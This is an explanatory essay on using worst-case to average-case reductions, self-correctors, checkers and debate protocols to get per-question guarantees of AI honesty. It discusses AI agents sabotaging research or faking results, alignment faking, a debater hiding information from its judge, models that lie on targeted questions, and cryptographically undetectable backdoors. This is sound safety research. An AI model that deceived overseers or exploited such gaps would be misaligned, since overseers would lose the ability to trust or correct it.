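# Worst-case to average-case reductions for overseeing AI

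## What does honesty on average leave unprotected?

Developers score an AI model's answers to sample questions in training and testing, then estimate how often it goes wrong on questions of that kind. In theoretical computer science, a worst-case to average-case reduction uses a solver that is right on most inputs to answer any given input correctly. For AI oversight, the hope is to use a model that is honest on most questions to get an answer the overseer can trust on any particular question.

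Suppose a model answers a million questions and is dishonest on 0.1% of them. Its score would be the same whether those 1,000 dishonest answers were scattered across trivia questions or were its answers to all 1,000 questions about security holes in code it wrote.

More testing is not a practical way to rule out every dishonest answer. An overseer who finds no dishonest answers to about 3,000 randomly chosen questions can be 95% confident that the rate of dishonest answers is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that none of the million answers is dishonest, the overseer would have to check 950,000 of them and be able to recognise any dishonest answer among them.

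### Two kinds of guarantee

A question distribution is a set of possible questions with a probability attached to each: a chatbot's traffic on a typical day, say, or the items in a benchmark. Call it μ. Write f(x) for the right answer to question x and M(x) for the model's answer. The error rate is the probability that the two differ when μ supplies the question, and an average-case guarantee is a bound ε on that rate:

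Pr over x from μ [ M(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

A per-question guarantee, also called a worst-case guarantee, has a different shape. Let S(x, r) be the answer that comes out of the overseer's whole procedure, including its calls to the model, where r stands for the overseer's own random choices. Then:

for every x: Pr over r [ S(x, r) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ δ

The average-case line takes the probability over questions, so good results on most questions can mask a bad result on one. The per-question line puts "for every x" outside the probability, so the bound applies to each question separately. It holds even if an adversary with full knowledge of the model and the procedure picks x, because the adversary cannot predict r.

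An average-case guarantee protects some individual questions. If μ gives a question a probability greater than ε, a deterministic model that meets the bound cannot get it wrong, because that one error would break the bound. In the example above, each question has a probability of one in a million, which is a thousand times smaller than ε, so none is protected this way. The protection covers only very common questions, which are seldom the ones an overseer worries about.

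*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap from the user's side. Bob, who is studying for an algebra exam, asks a language model a question he cannot solve, and it answers 42. He has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from that whether 42 is right. The paper proposes training the model to prove each answer to a fixed checking algorithm. For every question, the checker accepts a wrong answer with at most a small fixed probability, however powerful the system trying to fool it. The model's ability to produce acceptable proofs is still only average-case, so Bob may get no accepted answer to some questions. This is a good trade where such a checker is available, but somebody has to write it and prove it sound, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a research plan is sensible.

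Writing the model as M(x) assumes that it is a fixed function, or stateless, meaning that its answer to a question does not depend on what else anyone asks it. Its answers may still be random, as long as the odds depend on the question alone. An ordinary chat session breaks this assumption, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. An overseer can try to restore it by putting every question to a fresh copy with no memory or other context. A reduction typically asks several related questions to settle one, and an error rate measured on isolated questions is no guide to how a model will answer when it can see them all together.

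### Honest answers and correct ones

An answer is honest if it is the model's best guess, even if it is incorrect. Without a patient's blood test results, for example, a model can give an honest but wrong diagnosis.

Formal work often treats honesty and correctness as the same thing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define honesty as outputting correct answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of them work, distinguishes the two in its research agenda. According to the agenda's *Computational Complexity Theory* page, honesty is intuitively necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and a theorem about honesty alone might need weaker assumptions. As a first guess at a definition, the page counts a model as honest if no small circuit built out of calls to the model can do much better than chance at telling the model's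 correct runs from its incorrect ones. If such a circuit could pick out the wrong answers, the model had the means to avoid them, so ignorance would not excuse them.

A reduction's proof can bound either a model's errors or its dishonesty, depending on whether f(x) is defined as the true answer or as the answer the model would give if it were honest. But reductions need f to have a particular mathematical structure, and there is no obvious reason why a model's honest opinions should have it.

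### A safety case built on an average

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who could not have answered it alone decides who won. Developers then train the systems on the judge's decisions. They are betting that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that arguing honestly earns the most reward.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The argument is a chain of four claims. The first is that debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain much by changing its policy. The second is that in any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in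 at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat larger ε. The fourth is that the deployment can tolerate errors at rate ε without an unacceptable outcome.

Even if a system is honest on average, nobody can tell where its errors fall. The sketch therefore treats each error as if the system had picked it to do the most harm, and tries to arrange a setting in which a few such errors achieve little. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The paper counts only if it survives repeated debates about whether it is true. Successful sabotage is supposed to take some minimum number of bad actions, and the overseer calculates whether the error rate allows that many in one run.

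Suppose an AI has an error rate of 0.1% and takes 10,000 actions per run, so the expected number of bad actions is ten. If sabotage takes only one bad action, the argument fails. If it takes 100, the argument looks safe, but the average would also be ten if every tenth run contained 100 bad actions and the other nine contained none. So even in this case, a bound on the average is not enough, and the errors must also not cluster. There is some reason to fear that they will, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists shared weights, data and training processes among the reasons why AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones.

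Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch does not cover high-stakes contexts, where a handful of bad actions can do great harm. The claim about tolerance fails there by definition. The claim about a steady error rate also fails, because correcting the model after the damage is too late, and a model that only pretended to be aligned during training could change its behaviour.

They offer two hopes for such contexts. The first is to apply something like the continued training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and to generate many candidates to cut the expected loss further. They think this might repair the claim about the error rate but would only partly help with tolerance. The second is that evidence gathered for the first two claims might support more than it was meant to. For example, a method for finding the contexts in which a model misbehaves could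 supply training data that closely resembles deployment. They add that a proven bound on the error rate should in practice raise confidence that the model is not egregiously misaligned, and that human judges may err less where the stakes are higher, which would leave only harmless mistakes. They say they are far from confident in any of this.

The suggestion about harmless mistakes deserves the most suspicion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The two claims could both be true if reviewers reliably notice serious errors. But they conflict where errors are both serious and hard to notice, and a safety argument has to cover those errors.

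### How far the theorems on debate reach

The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which a prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator, Bob, assigns them probabilities. Alice is rewarded for pointing out which probabilities are wrong and whether they are too high or too low. The protocol is designed to fix a known weakness of earlier ones, in which a dishonest debater could win with an argument whose flaw neither side could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets an average-case goal, under which a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering model to be right on almost all questions from μ. The paper's theorem, in a version that corrects an error in an earlier preprint, puts the probability of a correct answer above 1 − 5ε. The result is an average because Bob's probabilities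 only need to be indistinguishable to Alice from the truth on average over the questions.

The theorem has two main conditions. Alice must be able to answer the subquestions she raises, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. Stability is measured by a number ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. An error rate of 0.1% requires ε = 0.0002. With ρ = 4 and five levels, each condition may then fail on at most about one question in 20 million. For the million equally likely questions above, this means neither condition may fail on any question, so the theorem comes close to requiring its conditions to hold on every question even though it only bounds the average error.

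A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives a guarantee for each question. Bob can either show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick one subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds, for further debate. Suppose Alice's claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and she asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so a random pick among those finds a false one with probability at least 1/4. If she had instead asserted that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry could have changed the result, and Bob would have won by objecting. Over d levels of debate, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever the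 question and whatever Alice does, and repeating the debate raises it.

This guarantee holds for each question, but catching a false claim with 99% probability can take about 4,700 runs when ρ = 4 and there are five levels. Any of those runs may end in a human judgment. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by querying it. True claims also lose if they lack a sufficiently insensitive argument. The guarantee applies only to the game itself, and it assumes that Bob follows his instructions and that the judge is always right about the final subclaim. It does not extend to a model that learned from debates and now answers on its own.

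Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study that missing step in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. An honest winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it. Fallible judges make the problem worse. A learner can master some problems with d mistakes under a perfect judge, but on those same problems k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, k wrong labels need not add much more than k mistakes in the long run.

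Even if the judge reached the correct verdict on every question, a debater with many ways to win could choose among them to serve a second purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study such a debater in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, it can distort each report by too little to lose the debate, and the information it passes to the judge about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

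### Why complexity theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has long examined the difference between solving a problem on most inputs and solving it on every input. AISI looks to it for the conditions under which an oversight scheme has good equilibria, proofs that some schemes are impossible, and bounds on error.

The discrete logarithm problem illustrates a worst-case to average-case reduction. Given a prime q and a number g whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders modulo q, the discrete logarithm of b is the exponent a for which gᵃ = b. A program that finds it for 99.9% of all values of b may still fail on the one we need. To guard against this, we can choose a random exponent r, run the program on b·gʳ, and subtract r from the output. Since b·gʳ is equally likely to be any nonzero remainder, the program is right about it with probability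 99.9%, for any b. The argument, which appears in *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023), turns a program that is right on a fraction p of inputs into one that is right on each input with probability at least p. A program built to give a wrong answer for one particular b could not do so reliably, because the number it receives carries no information about b.

All of this relies on the algebra of remainders, which human judgment lacks. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) face the same difficulty with interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted system convinces a weak checker. The classical results assume a mathematically specified computation, so they do not carry over directly when some steps consist of asking a person. Chen and colleagues recover versions of these results either when a small fraction of wrong replies does not change the outcome or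 when the replies follow a low-degree polynomial.

Researchers have three ways to extend honesty on average to a particular question. They can replace the question with random ones whose answers together determine its answer, as in the logarithm example. A program that does this is called a self-corrector. They can also ask related questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known rule, called a consistency constraint, so that a single lie produces a contradiction. Or they can change the model through adversarial reweighting, which gives more weight in training to inputs on which the model fails or seems likely to fail.

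## How can a program that is usually right be made right on every input?

The logarithm method randomises the input and then corrects the output for the change. A function that can be computed this way has a random self-reduction.

Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, define the term as follows. Take a function f whose inputs come from a set X, and let r be a random value that the overseer draws. The reduction consists of k query functions q₁, …, qₖ, each of which turns x and r into another input from X, and a recovery function R, which combines the k answers. Two conditions must hold:

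for every x and every i: qᵢ(x, r) takes each value in X with equal probability

for every x and every r: f(x) = R(x, r, f(q₁(x, r)), …, f(qₖ(x, r)))

The first condition concerns each query on its own, and a single query carries no information about x. Two queries may still be strongly correlated, and in most of the examples below, anyone who saw two of them could calculate x.

Uniform queries are convenient but not essential. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* allows any query distribution that is the same for all inputs of a given length. It also allows recovery to fail for up to a quarter of the values of r, because the most common result of 24t runs is wrong with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ.

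Cryptographers were the first to use such reductions. Erata and colleagues trace the idea to Goldwasser and Micali, who showed in 1984 that breaking certain encryption schemes is hard on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit the first formal definition to Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, who were studying how to hide an input from the computer that helps process it. The reduction gives cryptographers a reason to trust that a problem is hard, since anyone who could solve most cases could solve them all. By the end of the 1980s, other researchers were using the same implication to get reliable answers from buggy software. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) built self-correctors from random self-reductions, and Richard Lipton did so for polynomials. Their self-correctors only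 call the program, without examining its code.

### Linear functions

The simplest case is a function that is linear modulo a prime p, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), with all arithmetic on remainders modulo p. Every such function multiplies its input by some fixed number. Suppose a program P computes f correctly except on a fraction ε of the p possible inputs. We want f(x) for one particular x, which may well be among the exceptions. The self-corrector draws r at random from 0 to p − 1 and computes

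P(x + r) − P(r)

If both calls return the right value, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) + f(r) − f(r) = f(x). The call on r is wrong with probability ε, because r is random. The call on x + r is also wrong with probability ε, because adding a fixed x to a random r produces every remainder with equal probability. The probability that at least one call is wrong is at most the sum of these two probabilities, even though the calls are not independent. A trial therefore fails with probability at most 2ε, whatever x is.

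Take p = 101 and f(x) = 7x, and let P be wrong on 12 of the 101 inputs. One of these is 20, for which P returns 0 instead of 39. Suppose the corrector draws r = 50, and that neither 50 nor 70 is among the 12. It calls P on 70 and gets 86, calls it on 50 and gets 47, and subtracts to get 39. A trial can go wrong only if r or r + 20 is one of the 12 bad inputs, which happens for at most 24 of the 101 possible values of r, whichever inputs are bad.

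To reduce the failure rate, the corrector repeats the trial with fresh values of r and takes a majority vote. At an error rate of 1/8, each trial fails at most a quarter of the time. The majority of 51 trials can be wrong only if at least 26 fail, and the expected number of failures is at most 13. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, puts the chance of that below 0.2%, and an exact calculation gives about 0.006%. Every 18 or so additional trials cut the Hoeffding bound by another factor of ten.

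The argument needs 2ε to be less than 1/2, so P must be right on more than three quarters of its inputs. The number of trials needed grows as P's accuracy falls toward that threshold. Correcting a program that is right on a fraction 3/4 + c of inputs takes on the order of 1/c² trials (Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu, 2026, *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*).

For linear functions that map strings of bits to a single bit, no proof could remove the threshold. Two different functions of this kind disagree on exactly half of all strings. A program could match one function on half of the strings where they disagree and the other function everywhere else. It would then be right on exactly three quarters of all inputs for either function, and no procedure that only calls the program could tell which one it was meant to compute.

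Below the threshold, an overseer needs some independent knowledge of f. Asadi and colleagues study programs that multiply a vector by a fixed matrix. If the entries are bits and only one row of the matrix is non-zero, a program that always outputs zeros is right on half of all vectors, and a corrector can't tell from its output which such matrix it was meant to use. But if the corrector can also look up entries of the matrix, a quantum computer can recover the product for every vector from a program that is right on any fixed fraction of them. When the program takes roughly n steps on a vector of length n, their algorithm takes about n^(4/3), compared with n² for direct multiplication. ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the algorithm and the proof strategy.

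The two-query trick extends to other arithmetic, such as multiplication modulo a number, which Warmbrand (2003) covers in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The corrector splits both factors at random, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, has the program multiply each part of x by each part of y, and adds the four products. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time.

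Self-correction is also useful in hardware security. Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, consider an attacker who disturbs a chip with voltage glitches while it uses a secret key. They replace each vulnerable operation, such as modular exponentiation, with several randomised versions and take a majority vote. Because the chip then handles randomised values, its power consumption reveals less about the key. They measured a hundredfold drop in this leakage.

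Finding a reduction for a new function has usually required an expert. *Learning Randomized Reductions* describes software that runs a program at random related inputs and fits equations to the results. With a fixed list of query functions, the software found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid, a function common in neural networks. When language models could propose other query functions, it found reductions for 64. Many of the 80 functions take real numbers as inputs, and there is no uniform distribution over all the real numbers, so an equation linking f(x) to f(x + r) and f(r) does not by itself give these functions the guarantee that the linear case has.

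### Polynomials and the permanent

The same idea works for a polynomial of any degree d in any number of variables, as long as the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than d + 1. The input x is now a list of numbers. The corrector draws a random list b of the same length and calls the program on x + b, x + 2b, and so on up to x + (d + 1)b. These points lie on a line through x in a random direction, and each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input.

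Along this line, f depends only on the multiple of b. Write h(z) for f(x + zb). This is a polynomial in the single variable z, its degree is at most d, and d + 1 values are enough to determine it. The corrector works out h from the program's answers and reads off h(0), which is f(x). For a quadratic function, the recovery formula is

f(x) = 3f(x + b) − 3f(x + 2b) + f(x + 3b)

According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Beaver and Feigenbaum first gave this construction, in terms of arithmetic circuits. Lipton restated it for polynomials and pointed out that it applies to the permanent of a matrix.

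The permanent of an n × n matrix has one term for every way of picking n entries with exactly one from each row and column. Each term is the product of the entries picked, so the permanent of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The determinant has the same terms with some of the signs reversed. Determinants are easy to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute permanents. Doing so is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. But the permanent is a polynomial of degree n, so its value at any given matrix can be worked out from its values at n + 1 suitably chosen random matrices. An efficient program that was right about nearly all matrices would therefore lead to an efficient randomised method for all of them, and for all of those counting problems too.

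The program must be right on nearly all inputs because a trial now makes d + 1 calls and fails if any of them goes wrong, so its failure rate can be as high as (d + 1)ε. For 20 × 20 matrices, a program that is wrong 1% of the time can spoil up to 21% of trials, which a majority vote can handle. With the same error rate, the bound for 100 × 100 matrices is 101%, so it guarantees nothing.

Error-correcting codes remove this dependence on the degree. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, explains the connection. If we list the value of f at every input, the same list for a program that is usually right is a damaged copy, and self-correction repairs one entry of the copy while reading only a few others. Reading d + 1 values gives only just enough to determine the polynomial, so one wrong value ruins the result. Trevisan describes a corrector that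 reads 3d values from the line and passes them to the Berlekamp–Welch decoding algorithm, which finds the right polynomial as long as fewer than d of the values are wrong. If the program's error rate is below 1/12, fewer than d/4 values are wrong on average, so at least three quarters of trials have fewer than d wrong values.

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, introduced this kind of decoder, and later work went further. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) compares four results for the permanent:

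| Share of n × n matrices the program must get right | How the corrector recovers the answer | Where the random matrices lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/(3n) | interpolation | on a line |
| slightly over 3/4 | Berlekamp–Welch decoding | on a line |
| slightly over 1/2 | Berlekamp–Welch decoding | on a curve |
| 1/(a polynomial in n) | list decoding | on a curve |

As *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) explains, the decoder works even when almost half of the values are wrong, if it reads enough of them. On a line, this only works for programs that are right more than three quarters of the time, because errors can bunch together. A program that is wrong on a quarter of all matrices could be wrong at half the points on half the lines. On a random curve, such as x + zb + z²c with both b and c random, any two points are independent of each other, so heavy bunching is rare. List decoding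 works when most values are wrong, but it returns several candidates, and the corrector needs another way to choose among them.

Every function from n bits to a yes or no agrees with some polynomial of degree at most n. For example, "either x₁ or x₂ or both" becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. This is not enough to let a corrector handle every yes-or-no question, because the corrector queries the polynomial at inputs such as (2, 3), which don't correspond to any of the original questions. A system that answers the original questions well may be unable to give the polynomial's value there. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also prove that NP-complete problems probably have no random self-reduction of their own in which the corrector chooses all its queries in advance.

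### Testing, correcting and checking

A self-corrector does not detect when the program is wrong too often to be corrected. An overseer who can recognise right answers can estimate the error rate from a random sample. Other overseers can use a self-tester, which estimates the error rate by comparing the program's answers with one another and with some simple fact about f.

For linear functions, the main part of the self-tester is the linearity test of Blum and colleagues. It draws x and y at random and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Suppose this check fails with probability at most η. Now take any input x, and run the self-corrector on it twice, with independent random values r and s. The two runs agree, that is, P(x + r) − P(r) = P(x + s) − P(s), if both of these hold:

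P(x + r) + P(s) = P(x + r + s)

P(x + s) + P(r) = P(x + r + s)

Each line is a linearity check on two independent random inputs, so the chance that either fails is at most 2η. Two runs can agree this often only if one value comes up in at least a fraction 1 − 2η of all runs. For example, if the test fails 1% of the time, the corrector returns the same value at least 98% of the time for every x. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) contains a formal proof for bit strings, with a slightly weaker bound of about 1 − 4η.

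This shows that the corrector settles on one value, but not that the value is right. If we want 7x and the program computes 8x on every input, it passes every linearity check. Warmbrand describes a neighbour test that catches such errors by drawing z at random and checking whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7. The tester has to know that the true function's value rises by 7 at each step, which the program's internal consistency cannot show.

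The amount of testing is moderate. Warmbrand gives a self-tester for modular multiplication that reaches 99% confidence with about 6,900 linearity checks and 190 neighbour checks. It passes programs with an error rate of at most 1/864 and rejects those with an error rate of 1/16 or more, but may do either for programs in between. The corrector works for error rates up to 1/16, so it can correct any program that the tester reliably passes.

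*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced a third tool, the result checker, which tests the program's answer to one given input. The checker accepts with high probability if the program is right on every input, and rejects with high probability if the answer to the given input is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

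UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives the example of a program that multiplies two matrices A and B and returns S. The checker draws a random vector r and compares Sr with A(Br). For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of computing AB takes a billion multiplications, and the check takes three million. If S is wrong, Sr and A(Br) match only if S − AB maps r to zero. When the entries are remainders modulo p, the chance of this is at most 1/p.

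The checker and the corrector protect an overseer against different failures. If the program is wrong on 10% of inputs, including the one that matters, a corrector for a linear function still finds the right answer, while a checker can only reject the wrong one. If the program is wrong on 90% of inputs, the corrector's answer can't be trusted, but the checker is still safe to use. The fixed checking algorithm that gave Bob his guarantee in the algebra example is similar to a result checker, except that it needs the model to supply a proof.

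All three tools are supposed to be simpler than the program they are used on. Warmbrand requires a tester to run faster than any correct program for f, which ensures that it isn't just computing f again. Comparing P with a second program would be less reliable, since whoever wrote the second program may have made the same mistake. But somebody has to find a suitable property of f. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007) write in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* that most earlier work relied on special properties of particular functions. They construct checkers for a whole class of problems defined only by computational difficulty. The class includes deciding whether a network is connected, but each problem in it still has an exact mathematical specification.

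### What the proof assumes

A self-corrector's guarantee depends on four assumptions besides the reduction itself. The program must be a fixed function, its error rate must be defined over the distribution the queries come from, its answers must allow exact recovery, and the error rate must be below the threshold.

The two-query corrector can fail if the program remembers earlier questions and so is not a fixed function. Such a program might answer every isolated question correctly but, when it receives two numbers in succession, subtract one from the other and add 1 to its second answer if the difference is a certain x*. Tests on single questions would put its error rate at zero, but every trial of the corrector on x* would fail. Sending each query to a fresh copy of the program prevents this only if the copies cannot share what they receive.

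Reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers have an additional weakness. Feigenbaum and Fortnow require the later queries to have the right distribution only if the earlier answers were correct, so one false answer could make the program more likely to get the next query wrong.

The program's error rate also has to be measured on inputs distributed like the corrector's queries. A program might be right about every number below a million, and its users might never ask about any others. But if p has 20 digits, a random remainder is almost never that small, so the program's record with its users is no guide to its accuracy on the corrector's queries. The two distributions don't have to match exactly. Trevisan discusses smooth decoders, which may favour some queries as long as none is more than c times as likely as under the uniform distribution. Similarly, for any distribution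 μ, if no query is more than c times as likely as it is under μ, an error rate of ε under μ becomes at most cε per query. With ε = 0.1% and c = 10, that is 1%, which a two-query corrector can easily handle.

Interpolation magnifies small errors, which is a problem when the program's answers are only approximately right. In the quadratic formula above, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so an error of up to e in each value can produce an error of 7e in the result. For degree d the factor is 2^(d+1) − 1. At degree 20, errors of one millionth in each of 21 values can add up to an error of about 2. Arithmetic modulo a prime avoids this problem because every value is either exactly right or counts as an error. *Testing Permanent Oracles* (2012) avoids interpolation for this reason, since it deals with programs that approximate the permanent of matrices with real or complex entries. It tests a program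 by comparing its answers for large and small matrices, but this method does not produce a corrector.

The vote may not reveal an error rate above the threshold. With the program that computes 8x everywhere, all 51 trials give the same wrong answer. A unanimous vote is evidence that the answer is right only if the overseer already has reason to believe the program is usually right.

### From bugs to lies

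To apply the proof to honesty, put a model M in place of the program and let f(x) be the honest answer to question x, so that a lie counts as an error. Suppose that f has a random self-reduction with k queries, and that M is a fixed function that lies on at most a fraction ε of questions from the distribution that the queries follow. Then:

for every x: Pr over r [ recovered answer ≠ f(x) ] ≤ kε

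If kε is less than 1/2, the overseer can make the chance of a wrong answer as small as they like by taking a majority vote over enough trials. This guarantee holds for each question, which testing alone could not ensure, and it would hold even if the model had a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on selected inputs.

To make the vote on a single question come out wrong more often than not, M would therefore have to lie on at least a fraction 1/(2k) of all questions, which is a quarter of them with two queries. If M lied that often, an overseer who can recognise a lie would have a 95% chance of finding one among 11 random questions.

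## Can the same method repair a learned model?

A self-corrector never looks for errors in the program it calls, so it could in principle work against a backdoor that nobody can detect. Such backdoors exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could build in a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell the trick to applicants.

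Their first construction can add a backdoor to any model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature checker that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's output. An outsider would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The bank could test the model on billions of applications without finding the backdoor, although someone who read the code might notice the checker.

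The second construction is hidden even from people who can inspect every weight. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. It can then flip the model's decision on any input by adding a secret vector to that input. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems hard enough to base cryptography on. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because in practice all of a network's weights are usually trained, and nobody knows whether this backdoor would survive that.

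### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use random self-reduction to remove backdoors without detecting them. They borrow a comparison to handwashing from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. Washing your hands removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The definition of a backdoor here is very broad, because an attacker can supply any of the many models that meet a given standard of average accuracy. A repair is secure if the attacker's choice barely affects the result. Under this requirement, called canonicalisation, the repaired answers must be nearly the same as those of a canonical model, which depends on the true labels and the defender's procedure but not on the attacker's model.

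The canonical model can still be wrong. If the true labels follow a simple rule except at a few inputs, the canonical model may follow the rule everywhere, in which case the repaired answers at those inputs will be wrong too. The overseer therefore gets a per-question guarantee that the answer agrees with the canonical model, but only an average-case guarantee that it agrees with the truth.

A global repair produces a whole clean model, while a local repair takes one input and returns only the clean model's answer to it, which can take far fewer resources. Either kind must use fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender could just train one to replace the suspect model.

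The repair works if the supplied model is accurate on average and the true labels belong to a suitable family, such as functions that are nearly linear. The defender can check the first condition on random labelled examples but generally has to take the second on trust, so Goldwasser and colleagues count only the second as a security assumption. They make no such assumption about the model, so the attacker, who cannot influence the true labels, can make the model as malicious as they like, provided it is accurate enough on average.

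This separation is less clear if the aim is honesty. Defining f(x) as the answer the model would give if it were honest makes the labels depend on the model, so an assumption about the labels is also an assumption about the model.

### Repairing one answer

Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from a bounded region of n-dimensional space. The region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The labels are close to a linear function, here a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The defender wants the value at a point x*, which the attacker may have chosen.

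The classic corrector would draw a random point u and add the model's answers at u and x* − u. This works for remainders modulo p because they wrap around, which makes each query uniformly random. In a bounded region, which does not wrap around, the second query can fall outside. For example, if the region is the interval from 0 to 1, x* is 0.2 and u is 0.7, then x* − u is −0.5. Even when the second query lands inside, its distribution depends on x*, so an attacker targeting a particular x* can put errors where the queries for it are likely to fall.

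Goldwasser and colleagues replace this with correlated sampling:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the region.
3. Choose a second point x′ on this line, with a probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹ at distance r from x*.

Taken alone, x′ is also uniformly distributed over the region, so an average-case guarantee applies to both points. A linear function changes at a constant rate along the line, which means that two values are enough to work out a third. If x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate is

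[ r·M(x′) − r′·M(x) ] / (r − r′)

Choosing x′ evenly along the line would put too many queries near x*. In a ball of radius 1 centred at x*, half of the points chosen evenly along a radius lie within 1/2 of x*. In 100 dimensions, the region within that distance contains less than 10⁻³⁰ of the ball's volume, so an attacker could make the model wrong throughout it without visibly affecting average accuracy.

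The same geometry makes the repair very sensitive to small errors. In 100 dimensions, half of the ball's volume lies more than 0.993 from the centre. Two random points on the same radius are therefore usually far from x* and close to each other, so the defender has to extend a short segment over a long distance. If x is at 0.997 and x′ is at 0.986, the estimate weights their answers by about −90 and 91, so errors of up to e in the answers can produce an error of about 180e in the estimate. The typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the error in the estimate grows in proportion to n.

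The procedure discards pairs that are too close together, meaning those where the weight on M(x′) is more than 4n in magnitude. On average, at least one pair in eight passes. The procedure then takes the median of the remaining estimates, because a minority of very wrong answers cannot move the median very far.

For a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the label, and the label to be within δ/(20n) of a linear function, each on at least 99% of inputs. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.00005, so the model can differ from the linear function by 0.0001 at a typical point. The weights on the two answers can be as large as 401 and 400, so the final error can reach about 0.08. If the labels range from 0 to 1, the model has to be accurate to one part in 20,000, which noisy real-world data rarely allow.

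In return, the number of calls does not depend on n. With 3,200 pairs, or 6,400 calls, the chance of missing the target accuracy is below 0.02% for every x*. The repair uses no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear function takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. This saves few examples when n = 100. It saves more as n grows, but the model must also be more precise.

The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the error margin. An improved version stops them from pushing it systematically up or down if each label equals a linear function plus small, independent noise that is symmetric around zero. The defender compares the model with some labelled examples, estimates the slant the attacker introduced, and subtracts it. The repaired answers have the right average at every input. With about √n·ln n labelled examples, the error grows by a factor of n^0.9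 instead of n once n is large enough.

With the constants in the proof, the bound on the chance of failure stays above 100% until the defender has more than 10¹⁷ labelled examples. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at n = 100, though the algorithm may do better in practice.

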